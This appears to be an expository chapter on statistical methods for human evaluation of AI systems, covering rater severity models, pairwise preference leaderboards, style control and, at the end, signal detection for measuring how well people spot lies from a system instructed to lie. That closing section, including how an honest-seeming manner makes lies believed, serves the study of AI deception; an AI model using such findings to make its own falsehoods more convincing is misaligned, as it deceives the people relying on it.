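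Thresholds can also represent centrality, a rater's tendency to keep to the middle of the scale. If the rater in the first row had personal thresholds of −3 and 3, the output would get a 2 about 90% of the time instead of 55%. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate a more central rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds. Elsewhere in the paper, they state the opposite, that raters who avoid the extremes have closely spaced thresholds, but the arithmetic supports their measure.

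### Estimation and fit

A program fits the model by searching for the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that make the observed ratings most probable. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) does this for SummEval, a public dataset in which three experts and five crowd workers scored 1,600 machine-written summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The program started every quality, difficulty and severity at zero and adjusted them in small steps until the fit stopped improving.

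The data alone don't fix the scale's zero point, because the predictions would stay the same if every quality and every severity rose by one logit. The analyst has to set the zero point with an identification constraint. Cong and colleagues made the qualities, difficulties and severities each average zero, so a rater with a severity of zero is average for this panel, not necessarily correct. One such set of constraints is enough only if the raters' assignments overlap, because each unlinked group of raters and outputs can shift by its own constant without changing the predictions.

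To check the fit, an analyst compares each rating with the model's prediction. If an output has a predicted 0.9 probability of passing and a rater fails it, the residual is −0.9. The standard deviation of a single rating is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so the standardized residual is −3. The average of a rater's squared standardized residuals, called outfit, should be near 1. Infit is a similar average that gives more weight to ratings whose outcome was uncertain, so a single unexpected score affects it less. By convention, values between 0.5 and 1.5 are acceptable. Higher values suggest that the rater is erratic, and lower values suggest that the rater's scores vary less than the model predicts, perhaps because of centrality.

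The SummEval data passed the overall checks of fit. The standardized residuals had a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 1.015, close to the ideal 0 and 1. Separation reliability, the share of the variance in the estimated qualities that isn't estimation error, was 0.86. However, a good fit doesn't show that the estimates capture the right kind of quality. When Cong and colleagues compared the human estimates with those from a panel of seven language models, the correlation was 0.41 for all eight people and 0.69 for the three experts alone. The choice of raters therefore still mattered after the model had adjusted for severity.

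### The summarization ranking

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to OpenAI's summarization data, which has 15 raters, 19 sources of summaries and 6,312 ratings. They first measured agreement on 371 summaries that had at least two raters. Quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Two raters gave the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but the kappa values are low partly because many of the scores were 7s, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

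The adjustment changed the ranking. In the raw averages, T5 led the other models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then a large model trained with human feedback. After adjustment, the large human-feedback model and a smaller one of the same kind scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent how the models compare, because some models had lenient raters and others had raters who were harsh or kept to the middle of the scale.

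This conclusion depends on an awkward feature of the analysis. The researchers tried to include the source of the summary as a facet, a separate term in the model, but could not estimate that version. They then fitted a separate model to each of the 19 sources and compared the average qualities. Each of these fits has its own origin, and the meaning of the averages depends on what each fit set to zero:

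| Set to zero in each separate fit | What a source's average quality then shows |
|---|---|
| Average quality of the source's summaries | Nothing, because every source averages zero |
| Average severity of the source's raters | True quality minus that average severity |
| Severity of one rater who scored every source | Comparable quality, if that rater was equally severe throughout |

In the second case, the fits would leave in place the error they were meant to remove. Suppose two sources are equally good, but the first source's raters average −0.5 in severity and the second's average 0.5. If each fit centers its raters at zero, the first source comes out one logit better, just as it would look better in the raw scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't report which constraint they used or how they linked the fits. They point out that the raters of the large human-feedback model were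 severe on its summaries, but within the data for a single source, harsh raters and poor summaries produce the same low scores.

The reported results also suggest that something other than rater severity moved the ranking. For comparison, the researchers fitted a simpler model, again source by source, to the rounded average of the raters' scores. This model has no rater terms, but the large human-feedback model also rose from third place to second under it. One possible reason is the conversion to logits. A summary with the top mark on everything has no finite best estimate of quality, so its value depends on a convention or on prior assumptions, and this dataset has many top marks.

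It is also unclear how much rater severity affected the raw averages. According to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read. If all of them had, severity would cancel out when the averages were compared. The data may have been less balanced, since 19 summaries of each of the 639 articles would make 12,141 summaries, almost twice the number of ratings. (The paper also gives 639 as the number of summaries.) Severity could have put the human-feedback models at a disadvantage only if harsh raters scored them more often than they scored the other sources. A count of each rater's scores for each source would show whether they did, but the paper doesn't include one.

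If the harsh raters scored everything and were harsher on the human-feedback models, the difference reflects their taste. Fitting each source separately estimates a new severity for each rater on every source, so a rater's dislike of one model's summaries counts as severity toward that model. Removing that severity would discard part of the judgment the evaluation was meant to collect.

The separate fits also had little data. Each source has an average of 332 ratings, and a seven-point scale requires six parameters to describe each rater's severity and personal thresholds, or up to 90 for the whole panel. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that many of their estimates come from small samples and call the study a proof of concept.

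A joint model could test the new ranking without a source term. The source facet probably failed because every summary belongs to exactly one source, so raising a source's term by one logit and lowering the quality of all its summaries by one logit leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. An analyst could instead fit all 6,312 ratings at once, with one severity per rater, and then average the estimated qualities of each source's summaries. Resampling raters, each with all their ratings, would show how uncertain the ranking is. Until someone does this, the analysis supports neither the new ranking nor the old one.

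The findings about the raters are more secure, because the difference between two raters within one source doesn't depend on the origin. Rater 10 stood out as both severe and central, and an evaluator could reasonably review some of that person's scores with them. The paper also suggests flagging raters in the top and bottom 2.5% on each measure. On a panel of 15, that rule would flag the most extreme rater at each end even if everyone's work were good.

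### Fixed anchors and disordered thresholds

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, show how to give separate sets of ratings a common zero point. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from the comment's general sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. They took a hatefulness score for each comment and a difficulty for each question from the human ratings, and held these values fixed. They then estimated only the severities and thresholds of new raters, nine language models, on 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each. Because the comment scores are fixed, shifting all the models' severities by one logit would worsen the fit, so the severities can be compared directly with those of people. All nine models were more likely than the median person to mark a given comment as hateful.

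The summarization study could have done the same by fixing each rater's severity at one value for all 19 sources. The sources' average qualities would then have had the same zero point.

Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted the language models' ratings without anchors, so they had to link the two scales afterwards. They shifted all the human difficulties by one constant, chosen so that the sentiment question had the same difficulty on both scales. This takes little work, but if humans and models read the sentiment question differently, every other comparison of difficulties is off by the same amount. Several anchors would be safer. The comments' scores on the two scales correlated at 0.92, which doesn't depend on the constant.

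The study's most useful finding for other evaluators is that the language models' thresholds were in no consistent order for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Thresholds should rise from one step of the response scale to the next, because "strongly agree" should take more than "agree". If a three-point scale has thresholds of 1 and −1 instead of −1 and 1, the middle score is never the most likely one, however good or bad the output. Its probability peaks at about 16%, when the two extremes have 42% each.

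Agreement coefficients can fail to reveal this problem. Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was 0.76 among the language models, which most evaluators would accept. It was 0.70 among people, yet the model of the human ratings also uses only two of that question's original five categories. Raters can agree well about which comments call for violence without using the intermediate categories in an orderly way. An average of 3.5 on such a scale gives little information about how violent a comment is. The usual remedy is to merge categories until the thresholds are in order. Cong and colleagues instead required their thresholds to be in order, so their analysis could not have revealed that a scale was working badly.

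### Inconsistent raters and the hierarchical rater model

The many-facet Rasch model can overstate the precision of its estimates. When it estimates a student's ability from several essays, it treats each rating as independent evidence about the student. If a hundred raters scored the same five essays, the estimate of the student's ability would appear almost perfectly precise, even though no one knows how the student would have done on a sixth. The same problem arises when an analyst estimates a single quality level for an AI system from many ratings of a few answers.

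Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, avoid this by splitting the process into two stages. A student's ability and the difficulty of a question determine an unobserved "ideal rating" ξ of the answer. Each rater then gives score k with a probability proportional to

exp(−(k − ξ − φ)²/(2ψ²))

The bias φ moves the rater's scores up or down, and the spread ψ measures the rater's inconsistency. The standard model has no equivalent of ψ because it assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Patz and colleagues estimated both for raters of a Florida mathematics test. Rater 13 had a bias of −0.07 and a spread of 0.43, so an answer with an ideal rating of 3 on the 0-to-4 scale would get a 3 from this rater about 87% of the time. Rater 16, with a bias of −0.25 and a spread of 0.72, would give it a 3 only 52% of the time. A severity estimate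 alone would not reveal most of this difference.

The Florida data also show how little extra ratings of the same answers can add. These are the widths of the 95% intervals for two students' abilities, in logits:

| Ratings used | Student 492 | Student 175 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 questions, 2 ratings per answer | 2.21 | 2.20 |
| 11 questions, 2 ratings per answer | 1.73 | 1.26 |
| 11 questions, 6 ratings per answer | 1.73 | 1.50 |

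Adding questions made both students' intervals much narrower. Tripling the number of ratings left one student's interval unchanged and widened the other's, possibly because the additional raters disagreed about that student's work.

Patz and colleagues also compared the two models on simulated data with three raters, two of them unreliable. The many-facet Rasch model's 95% intervals contained the true difficulty of only two of the five questions, and its estimates were too close to the middle. Its interval for a typical student was 1.26 logits wide, compared with 2.18 for the hierarchical model. The hierarchical model was bound to do better because the researchers had generated the data from it. The real Florida data are stronger evidence. On those data, the hierarchical model had a BIC of 35,198, compared with 55,667 for the Rasch model (lower is better).

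### Severity that changes

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, relax several other assumptions at once. Their model keeps the step-by-step form but adds these terms:

| Assumption of the standard model | Added term |
|---|---|
| All raters respond equally strongly to quality | A discrimination for each rater |
| A rater is equally severe on every criterion | A severity for each rater and criterion |
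| A rater is equally severe toward every output | A personal deviation for each rater and output |
| The previous output doesn't matter | A shift in severity that depends on its quality |
| Raters discriminate equally well from start to finish | A smooth curve over the rating sequence |

The fourth term represents a contrast effect. If a rater's coefficient is 0.2 and the last output had a quality of 2, the rater's severity toward the next one rises by 0.4 logits on average. A mediocre answer therefore scores lower after an excellent answer than after a poor one. Random ordering spreads this effect evenly over systems but doesn't remove it from the individual scores. The curve in the last row tracks how sharply raters separate good outputs from bad, so it can show them warming up at first and tiring later. Modeling drift in severity requires a different extension.

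These additions need data that many evaluations lack. The evaluator has to record the order in which each rater saw the outputs, and estimating a separate deviation for each rater and output requires ratings on several criteria. Mignemi and colleagues also warn that it is hard to estimate how raters in general vary from a panel of about five.

In a comparison of AI systems, a separate term for each pair of rater and system would capture the rater's taste. The analyst must make these terms average zero over the raters of each system. Otherwise, a liking that all raters share could count as either taste or the system's quality. The separate fits to the summarization data have the same ambiguity.

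### Changing the model or questioning the data

When the many-facet Rasch model fits badly, Patz and colleagues and Mignemi and colleagues change the model. Sachdeva and Boudol follow an older tradition, in which the analyst chooses the Rasch model in advance, requires the data to fit it, and treats poor fit as a sign that something is wrong with the raters, the questions or the concept being measured.

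Rasch analysts would rather retrain a rater or rewrite a question than add a discrimination parameter for each rater, which measures how strongly the rater responds to quality. This sounds backwards to most statisticians, but there is a reason for it. Suppose two raters both have severity zero, but one responds twice as strongly to quality. An output of quality 1 passes with probability 0.73 from the ordinary rater and 0.88 from the more responsive one. At a quality of −1, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.12. The responsive rater is more lenient toward good outputs and harsher toward bad ones, so which rater looks harsher depends on the outputs they scored. A model with a discrimination for each rater describes this accurately but gives up invariance, because the comparison between raters then changes with the quality of the output. Sachdeva and Boudol do add interactions between raters and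 questions, 30 of 90 of which were significant, but they use them to find questions that don't work as intended, not to improve the scores.

One argument for changing the model is that a wrong model produces wrong answers with too much confidence, as in the simulation by Patz and colleagues. Another is that an analyst who insists on the Rasch model may remove raters until the rest fit. On a contested question, the raters removed may be the people whose views differ from the majority's.

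More flexible models have a less obvious version of the same problem. In a crossed design, the Rasch model's estimate of an output's quality depends only on its total score, so every rater counts equally. A model that estimates a discrimination for each rater gives more weight to those whose scores follow the estimated quality most closely, and that estimate comes largely from the other raters. This weighting is useful when the question has a right answer and some raters are careless, but when raters hold different views, it reduces the minority's influence without anyone having decided to do so. The Rasch model is therefore the better default for small panels and contested questions, with misfit as a reason to look at particular raters and outputs. The more flexible models are more useful with many raters and questions of fact.

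### What adjustment leaves in the scores

Adjustment can't remove a bias that all the raters share, such as a liking for confident prose, because the bias raises the estimated quality and leaves the severities unchanged. The hierarchical model's ideal rating doesn't remove it either, since Patz and colleagues describe that rating as essentially a consensus among the raters. Detecting a shared bias requires evidence from outside the panel. Zhang and Esposito compared their adjusted scores with customer support tickets and found that tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. That supports the direction of the improvement but not its size, because users' readiness to complain may also have changed.

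The tickets are also useful because the adjusted trend depends heavily on one reviewer, who scored every recording for two months, until May 21. If her standard had loosened in that time, the agent would have seemed to improve. However, the dashboard that counts the tickets launched on May 4, so it covers little of that period.

Adjustment also depends on how outputs are assigned to raters. Zhang and Esposito estimate severity from reviewers who scored parts of the same batch, which works only if difficulty played no role in who got which recording. If the stricter reviewer had received more interviews with bad connections, the severity estimate would have included some of that difficulty. Having both reviewers score the same recordings avoids the problem, unless someone chose those recordings because of their first scores. Patz and colleagues therefore warn about expert second readings,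 which can indicate that something was odd about the first score.

The adjustment also fails to remove differences of taste, because a single severity figure can't separate harshness from a rater's own reading of the task. Suppose one rater takes "helpful" to mean "complete" and scores short answers a point lower than the other raters do, but scores long answers the same. If half the answers are short, this rater looks half a point too severe. Adding half a point to all their scores leaves short answers half a point below the other raters' scores and long ones half a point above, so the rater's preference for a system that writes longer answers doesn't change.

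## Helpfulness ratings and pairwise preferences

An evaluator who asks raters which of two answers is better does not need to adjust for severity. Suppose a rater privately assigns each answer a utility and chooses the answer with the higher one. If each utility is the sum of the terms in the additive model, both include the rater's severity, r, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Centrality has no effect either, because a rater who halves every distance from the midpoint still ranks the better answer higher.

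Numerical ratings also cancel out differences in rater severity if each person rates both answers, but they remain sensitive to unusual uses of the scale. Pairwise choices avoid that problem but don't record how much better the preferred answer was. They can still be affected by some raters' tendency to favor the answer on the left, which random placement cancels on average, and by differences in how readily raters declare ties.

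### The Bradley–Terry model

Most preference leaderboards turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength β. If P is the probability that A beats B, then

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β_A − β_B

This is the yes/no Rasch model with a second system in place of the rater. Only differences between strengths matter, so a leaderboard can set the average to 1,000. By convention, it also scales the strengths so that a system with a 100-point lead wins 64% of votes and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%.

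The model has no term for the voter. A rater-specific version adds each rater's taste for each system, t, which is (s × r) in log-odds:

ln(P_r/(1 − P_r)) = (β_A − β_B) + (t_rA − t_rB)

Raters' severity still doesn't affect the results, but their tastes do, and the standard model averages those tastes over whoever voted. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes this as treating differences between users as noise around a shared ranking.

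Suppose 60% of raters choose A with probability 0.8 and the other 40% choose it with probability 0.3. If everyone votes equally often, A wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of votes. If the group sizes are swapped, A wins 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%.

| Voters | A's share of votes | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| First group only | 80% | 241 |
| Second group only | 30% | −147 |
| 60% first group, 40% second | 60% | 70 |
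| 40% first group, 60% second | 50% | 0 |

A loses its whole lead although neither system has changed. A population in which every person chooses A 60% of the time would also produce the 60% result. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives a similar example with six models, in which two different populations produce identical pairwise results and therefore the same ranking.

An evaluator who knows which votes came from the same person can use repeated votes to tell the two populations apart. A person who compared A and B twice would choose A both times with probability 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 42% in the mixed population, but only 36% in the uniform one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines where the assumption of one score per model fails on a large public leaderboard. It names differences between voters as one possible cause but can't isolate that cause with the available votes.

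### Who votes on the public leaderboards

That leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Anyone can enter a prompt on its website, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. Compar:IA, which the French government runs, works much the same way.

Scale AI, a data company, collects votes inside its own chat application. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users are verified and have one account each, 58% are under 35, and 89% have a college degree. One of the two answers always comes from the model the user was already talking to, so people who like a model probably supply more of its comparisons. Scale AI adds a term to adjust for this, but a single term can remove only the average advantage of being the current model.

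HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the research-participant company Prolific, pays its voters instead. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, recruited by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant sent the same messages to two models for at least three turns. The researchers then weighted the results to match the census.

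| Leaderboard | Who votes | Heavy voters | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Any visitor | Weights depend on the models, not the voter | Formula |
| Compar:IA | Any visitor | Unknown, because the released data have no user identifiers | Bootstrap over votes, in an analysis of the released data |
| SEAL Showdown | Verified users | 95.3% of comparisons come from people with fewer than 20 | Bootstrap |
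| HUMAINE | Paid participants | About one comparison each | Bayesian intervals |

People who vote often can shift a ranking just as a change in group sizes can. Suppose the two groups in the example are equally large, so that A would win 55% of votes if everyone voted once. If people in the first group vote three times as often as people in the second, A's share rises to 67.5% and its lead grows from 35 points to 127. Weighting each vote by one divided by the number of votes that person cast would restore the 55%, but the estimate would be somewhat less precise.

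According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena gives less weight to comparisons between models that appear often, so that new models with few votes are treated fairly. It also limits repeated copies of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and since September 2025 it has excluded users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. This filter is meant to remove arbitrary votes, but if it relies on agreement with the majority, it will also remove people with unusual tastes.

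Arena tells visitors that "the more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." More votes make the estimate more precise, but they make it more representative only if they come from people the existing voters represent poorly.

### Resampling voters instead of votes

A leaderboard's confidence intervals should reflect the number of people as well as the number of votes. Suppose 50 voters from the first mix in the example each compare A and B 20 times, for 1,000 votes. A quarter of the variance in single votes comes from lasting differences between people, so the variance of the average is 1 + 19 × 0.25 = 5.75 times what it would be if the votes were independent. The correct 95% interval for A's share runs from 53% to 67%, whereas treating the votes as independent would give 57% to 63%.

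A bootstrap that draws whole voters, each with all their votes, accounts for this. The analyst refits the Bradley–Terry model to every draw and takes the middle 95% of each model's scores as its interval. To compare two conditions judged by the same people, the analyst should draw the same people for both, as *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) does.

The correction is usually smaller than in this example, because a leaderboard voter rarely sees the same pair of models twice. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, has 1,200 pairs of ideas in 200 groups, and the pairs in each group are built from the same background papers. A comparable correction, resampling whole groups, widened the intervals by 11 to 27% and left the order of the models unchanged. These groups are based on shared papers rather than shared voters, so the figures for voters could be larger or smaller.

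Arena computed its intervals with a bootstrap until July 2025, when it switched to a faster formula that gives nearly the same results. In the example LMArena published with its ranking program, the only inputs are the two models and the winner. Intervals computed from those inputs can't reflect which votes came from the same person, and neither can the best and worst ranks Arena shows for each model, which it derives from the intervals. Arena (2026) also requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard, but those votes could come from far fewer than 1,000 people.

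### How much voters differ

Age made the largest difference in HUMAINE. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Older participants also declared more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% in the youngest group, so pairwise voting doesn't remove every difference in how people respond.

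Some movement in rank is due to chance, but chance would affect the ethnic and political groups too, so it is unlikely to explain why age stands out. The repeated-rater problem that weakened earlier findings about demographic groups hardly arises here, because the 119,890 judgments cover five questions per comparison, or about one comparison per participant. However, one comparison per person can't show how much people of the same age differ from one another.

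According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), Arena's public votes include no demographic information, so researchers have to group voters by the language of their prompts. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) ranked models separately by language family. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and Grok-4 fell to 52nd among voters who wrote in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. These shifts are weaker evidence about taste than the age differences are, because a model may write worse Arabic than English, which is a real difference in the system's performance.

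### PRISM and its follow-up

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was designed to connect preferences to the people who hold them. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who described their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI. Each then held about six conversations, some on any subject and others about their values or a controversy. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Because the same person rated all the answers, the researchers could convert the ratings into pairwise wins and so remove differences in how harshly people rate.

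The rankings depended on who took part. PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among Africans. Even random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. Participants chose their own subjects, so group rankings partly reflect what each group asked about, but people still differed when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

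In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favorite when shown with three randomly chosen others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. They may be right, but the 45% isn't strong evidence for it. If everyone had identical tastes and chose with some random error, a model that won 71% of its pairwise comparisons with each of three rivals would be the favorite of 45% of people shown all four.

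Two years later, 530 of the participants returned for a more direct test of individual taste. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a Llama model on everyone's PRISM ratings and another that was also adapted to each person's own ratings. Without knowing which was which, participants compared these two versions with the original model and a version given a description of the user. They chose the individually adapted model's first answer in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%. After full conversations, they rated the adapted model only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale.

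Most of the benefit therefore came from preferences that participants shared. The effect of individual tastes could still be larger than this suggests. The adaptation relied on two-year-old ratings of answers that the researchers had limited to 50 words, and a better method might have learned more from those ratings.

### Length and formatting: confound or quality

Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win votes. Arena's response, called style control, is to add these features to the Bradley–Terry model:

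ln(P/(1 − P)) = β_A − β_B + γz

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly voters respond to it. For length, z before standardization is the difference between the two answers' token (word fragment) counts divided by their sum. It is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, controlled for length, headers, lists and bold text, and found that length mattered most. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Style control has been Arena's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method.

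A leaderboard that rewards length encourages developers to make answers longer without making them more accurate. In *PRISM-X*, each additional 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. The two versions trained on human preferences, one pooled and one individually adapted, wrote about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model. That difference alone would predict 1.25 times the odds, which is most of the pooled version's actual advantage of 1.31. The individually adapted version still had a significant advantage after adjustment for length.

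But longer answers can also be better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation can add both length and quality, and their method would credit the whole improvement to length. Scale AI's results make this concern more serious. Its style control includes loading time, and users preferred answers that took longer to load, even though few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but slower models may also write better answers in ways that the other terms don't measure. If so, the length coefficient could also include the effect of unmeasured quality.

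The largest recent test, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA. In the statistical model with every feature, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more length with 8% higher odds. The association with length was much stronger among short answers (45%) than among long ones (6%). Voters who wanted complete answers would produce this pattern, but the effect of a simple preference for longer answers could also level off.

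Full adjustment for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. If it removed mainly bias, the new ranking should agree better with tests of ability that don't use votes. It didn't:

| Ranking | Correlation with a broad index of AI capabilities |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.72 |
| Adjusted for formatting | 0.70 |
| Adjusted for formatting, length and language | 0.64 |

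The comparison covers only 38 models, and the differences could be due to chance. Capability tests also miss much of what makes an answer helpful, such as whether a reader can follow it. The result gives no reason to think the adjusted ranking is more accurate, but it doesn't show that the unadjusted one is better.

Style control changes what the score measures by removing the effect of preferences such as a liking for longer answers. It doesn't correct for the evaluator's choice of panel, because nearly all voters may like longer answers, and a different panel would then show the same preference. A company that will show a model's answers to customers unedited should want the unadjusted ranking, provided the voters resemble its customers. A company that will extract facts from the answers and discard the formatting has more reason to prefer the adjusted ranking, though it would do better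 to test accuracy directly.

Using a single γ also applies the same style adjustment to every voter, although the three raters in the emoji benchmark responded to style very differently. The adjustment can therefore be too large for some people and too small for others. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, and they propose an experiment that randomly varies the formatting of the same content. This would show whether formatting changes votes, but an evaluator would still have to decide whether the change is a bias or a benefit to the reader.

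### Outsiders and the people who had the conversation

On the leaderboards, the person who wrote the prompt usually votes. Many other evaluations give transcripts to outsiders, who are cheaper and can each judge several systems. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) tested how well outsiders agree about such transcripts. The study used 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and recruited 124 crowd workers, 117 of whom passed the quality checks. Each worker took the perspective of the person seeking a film and rated 18 qualities from 1 to 5. The final data contain 1,053 ratings of whole conversations, about five per conversation.

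| Quality | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of an average of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the recommendations | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Interaction adequacy | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The last three qualities fell below 0.50, the study's threshold for poor reliability, and none of the 18 reached 0.75, its threshold for good reliability. Reaching 0.75 would take 7 raters per conversation for accuracy and 22 for humanness, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. Most of the other qualities were also hard to tell apart. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system rose and fell together, which Müller and colleagues interpret as a halo effect.

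A second analysis in the study gives a reliability of exactly zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues attribute the zeros to differences in rater severity, which this analysis counts as noise. But the figures in the table also count severity as noise, because their denominator includes rater variance. The two methods should therefore give similar results, as they do for the remaining quality, transparency. The zeros more likely come from a fault in fitting the second model.

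The low figure for humanness should also be interpreted with caution. Everyone in these conversations was human, so there may have been little real variation for raters to detect. The same raters might agree much more if the conversations included both people and chatbots.

Agreement among outside raters can't show whether they are right about the user. Five strangers may agree that a film recommendation was accurate because it matched the stated genre, even though the user had already seen the film and hated it. Müller and colleagues did not compare the workers' ratings with those of the original participants.

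*PRISM-X* made such a comparison, but with a language model as the outsider. GPT-4o received each participant's profile and the four transcripts from a trial, and picked that person's favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 68.8% of the time, so GPT-4o had considerable room for improvement. Yet when Kirk and colleagues combined all the simulated rankings, the estimated strengths of the models correlated at 0.99 with those from the human rankings. The simulation reversed the order of only the two best models, which were close in strength. This suggests that outsiders can find large average differences between systems without knowing what a particular user wanted. Human outsiders might do better or worse than GPT-4o.

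Whether the user or an outsider is the better judge depends on the quality being rated. A user knows best whether an answer suited her, but she may have asked because she didn't know the subject, and a mistake stated confidently can satisfy her. An outside expert can catch that mistake. An evaluator who wants outsiders to rate rapport or satisfaction should first collect ratings from some of the original users and check how well the outsiders predict them. In a test of film recommendations, the users could also report a week later whether they had watched the film and liked it.

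## Deception detection and Turing tests

Helpfulness is often a matter of opinion, but an evaluator who instructs a system to lie knows which of its statements are lies. The evaluator can therefore check raters' judgments and report the percentage correct or, if every statement was a lie, the percentage of raters fooled. Both figures depend on how trusting the raters are as well as how well the system lies.

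### Two raters with the same ability

Signal detection theory, a psychological theory of decisions under uncertainty, separates ability from trust. Raters see a mixture of lies and truths and label each statement. The hit rate, H, is the share of lies that a rater calls lies. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of truths that the rater calls lies. Sensitivity and criterion are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

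c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.16) is about −1, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that each statement gives the rater some amount of evidence of lying. The evidence from truths follows one bell curve and the evidence from lies another, with their centers d′ apart. The rater answers "lie" whenever the evidence passes a threshold, and c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves. c is positive for a trusting rater, who needs strong evidence to answer "lie," and negative for a suspicious one.

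Suppose two raters both have a d′ of 1, but one has a criterion of 0.5 and the other −0.5:

| Rater | Lies caught | Truths called lies | Correct if half are lies | Correct if a fifth are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting (c = 0.5) | 50% | 16% | 67% | 77% |
| Suspicious (c = −0.5) | 84% | 50% | 67% | 57% |

The raters are equally accurate when lies and truths are equally common. When lies are rarer, the trusting rater scores much higher, although neither rater's ability has changed.

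A test made only of lies can't separate the two raters' trust from their ability, because it measures only H, and z(H) = d′/2 − c has two unknowns. A rater who catches half the lies could be the trusting one in the table, someone who can't tell lies from truths and answers at random (d′ = 0, c = 0), or someone both very able and very trusting (d′ = 2, c = 1). If trusting raters judged system A and suspicious raters judged system B, A would fool people 50% of the time and B only 16%, even if both lied equally well.

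A system's manner can shift the criterion too. Suppose every statement from a system, true or false, sounds half a standard deviation more honest than usual. A rater with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward either answer would then catch 50% of its lies instead of 69%, and mistake 16% of its true statements for lies instead of 31%. The rater's d′ is still 1, but c has moved from 0 to 0.5. An evaluator measuring how many lies people will believe should count this honest manner against the system, though it doesn't affect how well people can tell when the system is lying.

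Percent correct is much less misleading than the share fooled if half the statements are true. With a d′ of 1, a rater with no leaning gets 69% right, just two points more than the raters in the table. Only a strong leaning, such as a c of 1.5, lowers the figure to 57%. In *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 experiments with 32,776 judgments, percent correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated. Leaving out true statements is therefore a worse mistake than using percent correct instead of sensitivity.

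### How much people differ as lie detectors

In most deception research, people judge other people, called senders. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 24,483 raters and found that they were right 54% of the time, recognizing 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.20 and a c of about 0.18, so the typical rater detects lies poorly and has a truth bias, a tendency to believe what people say.

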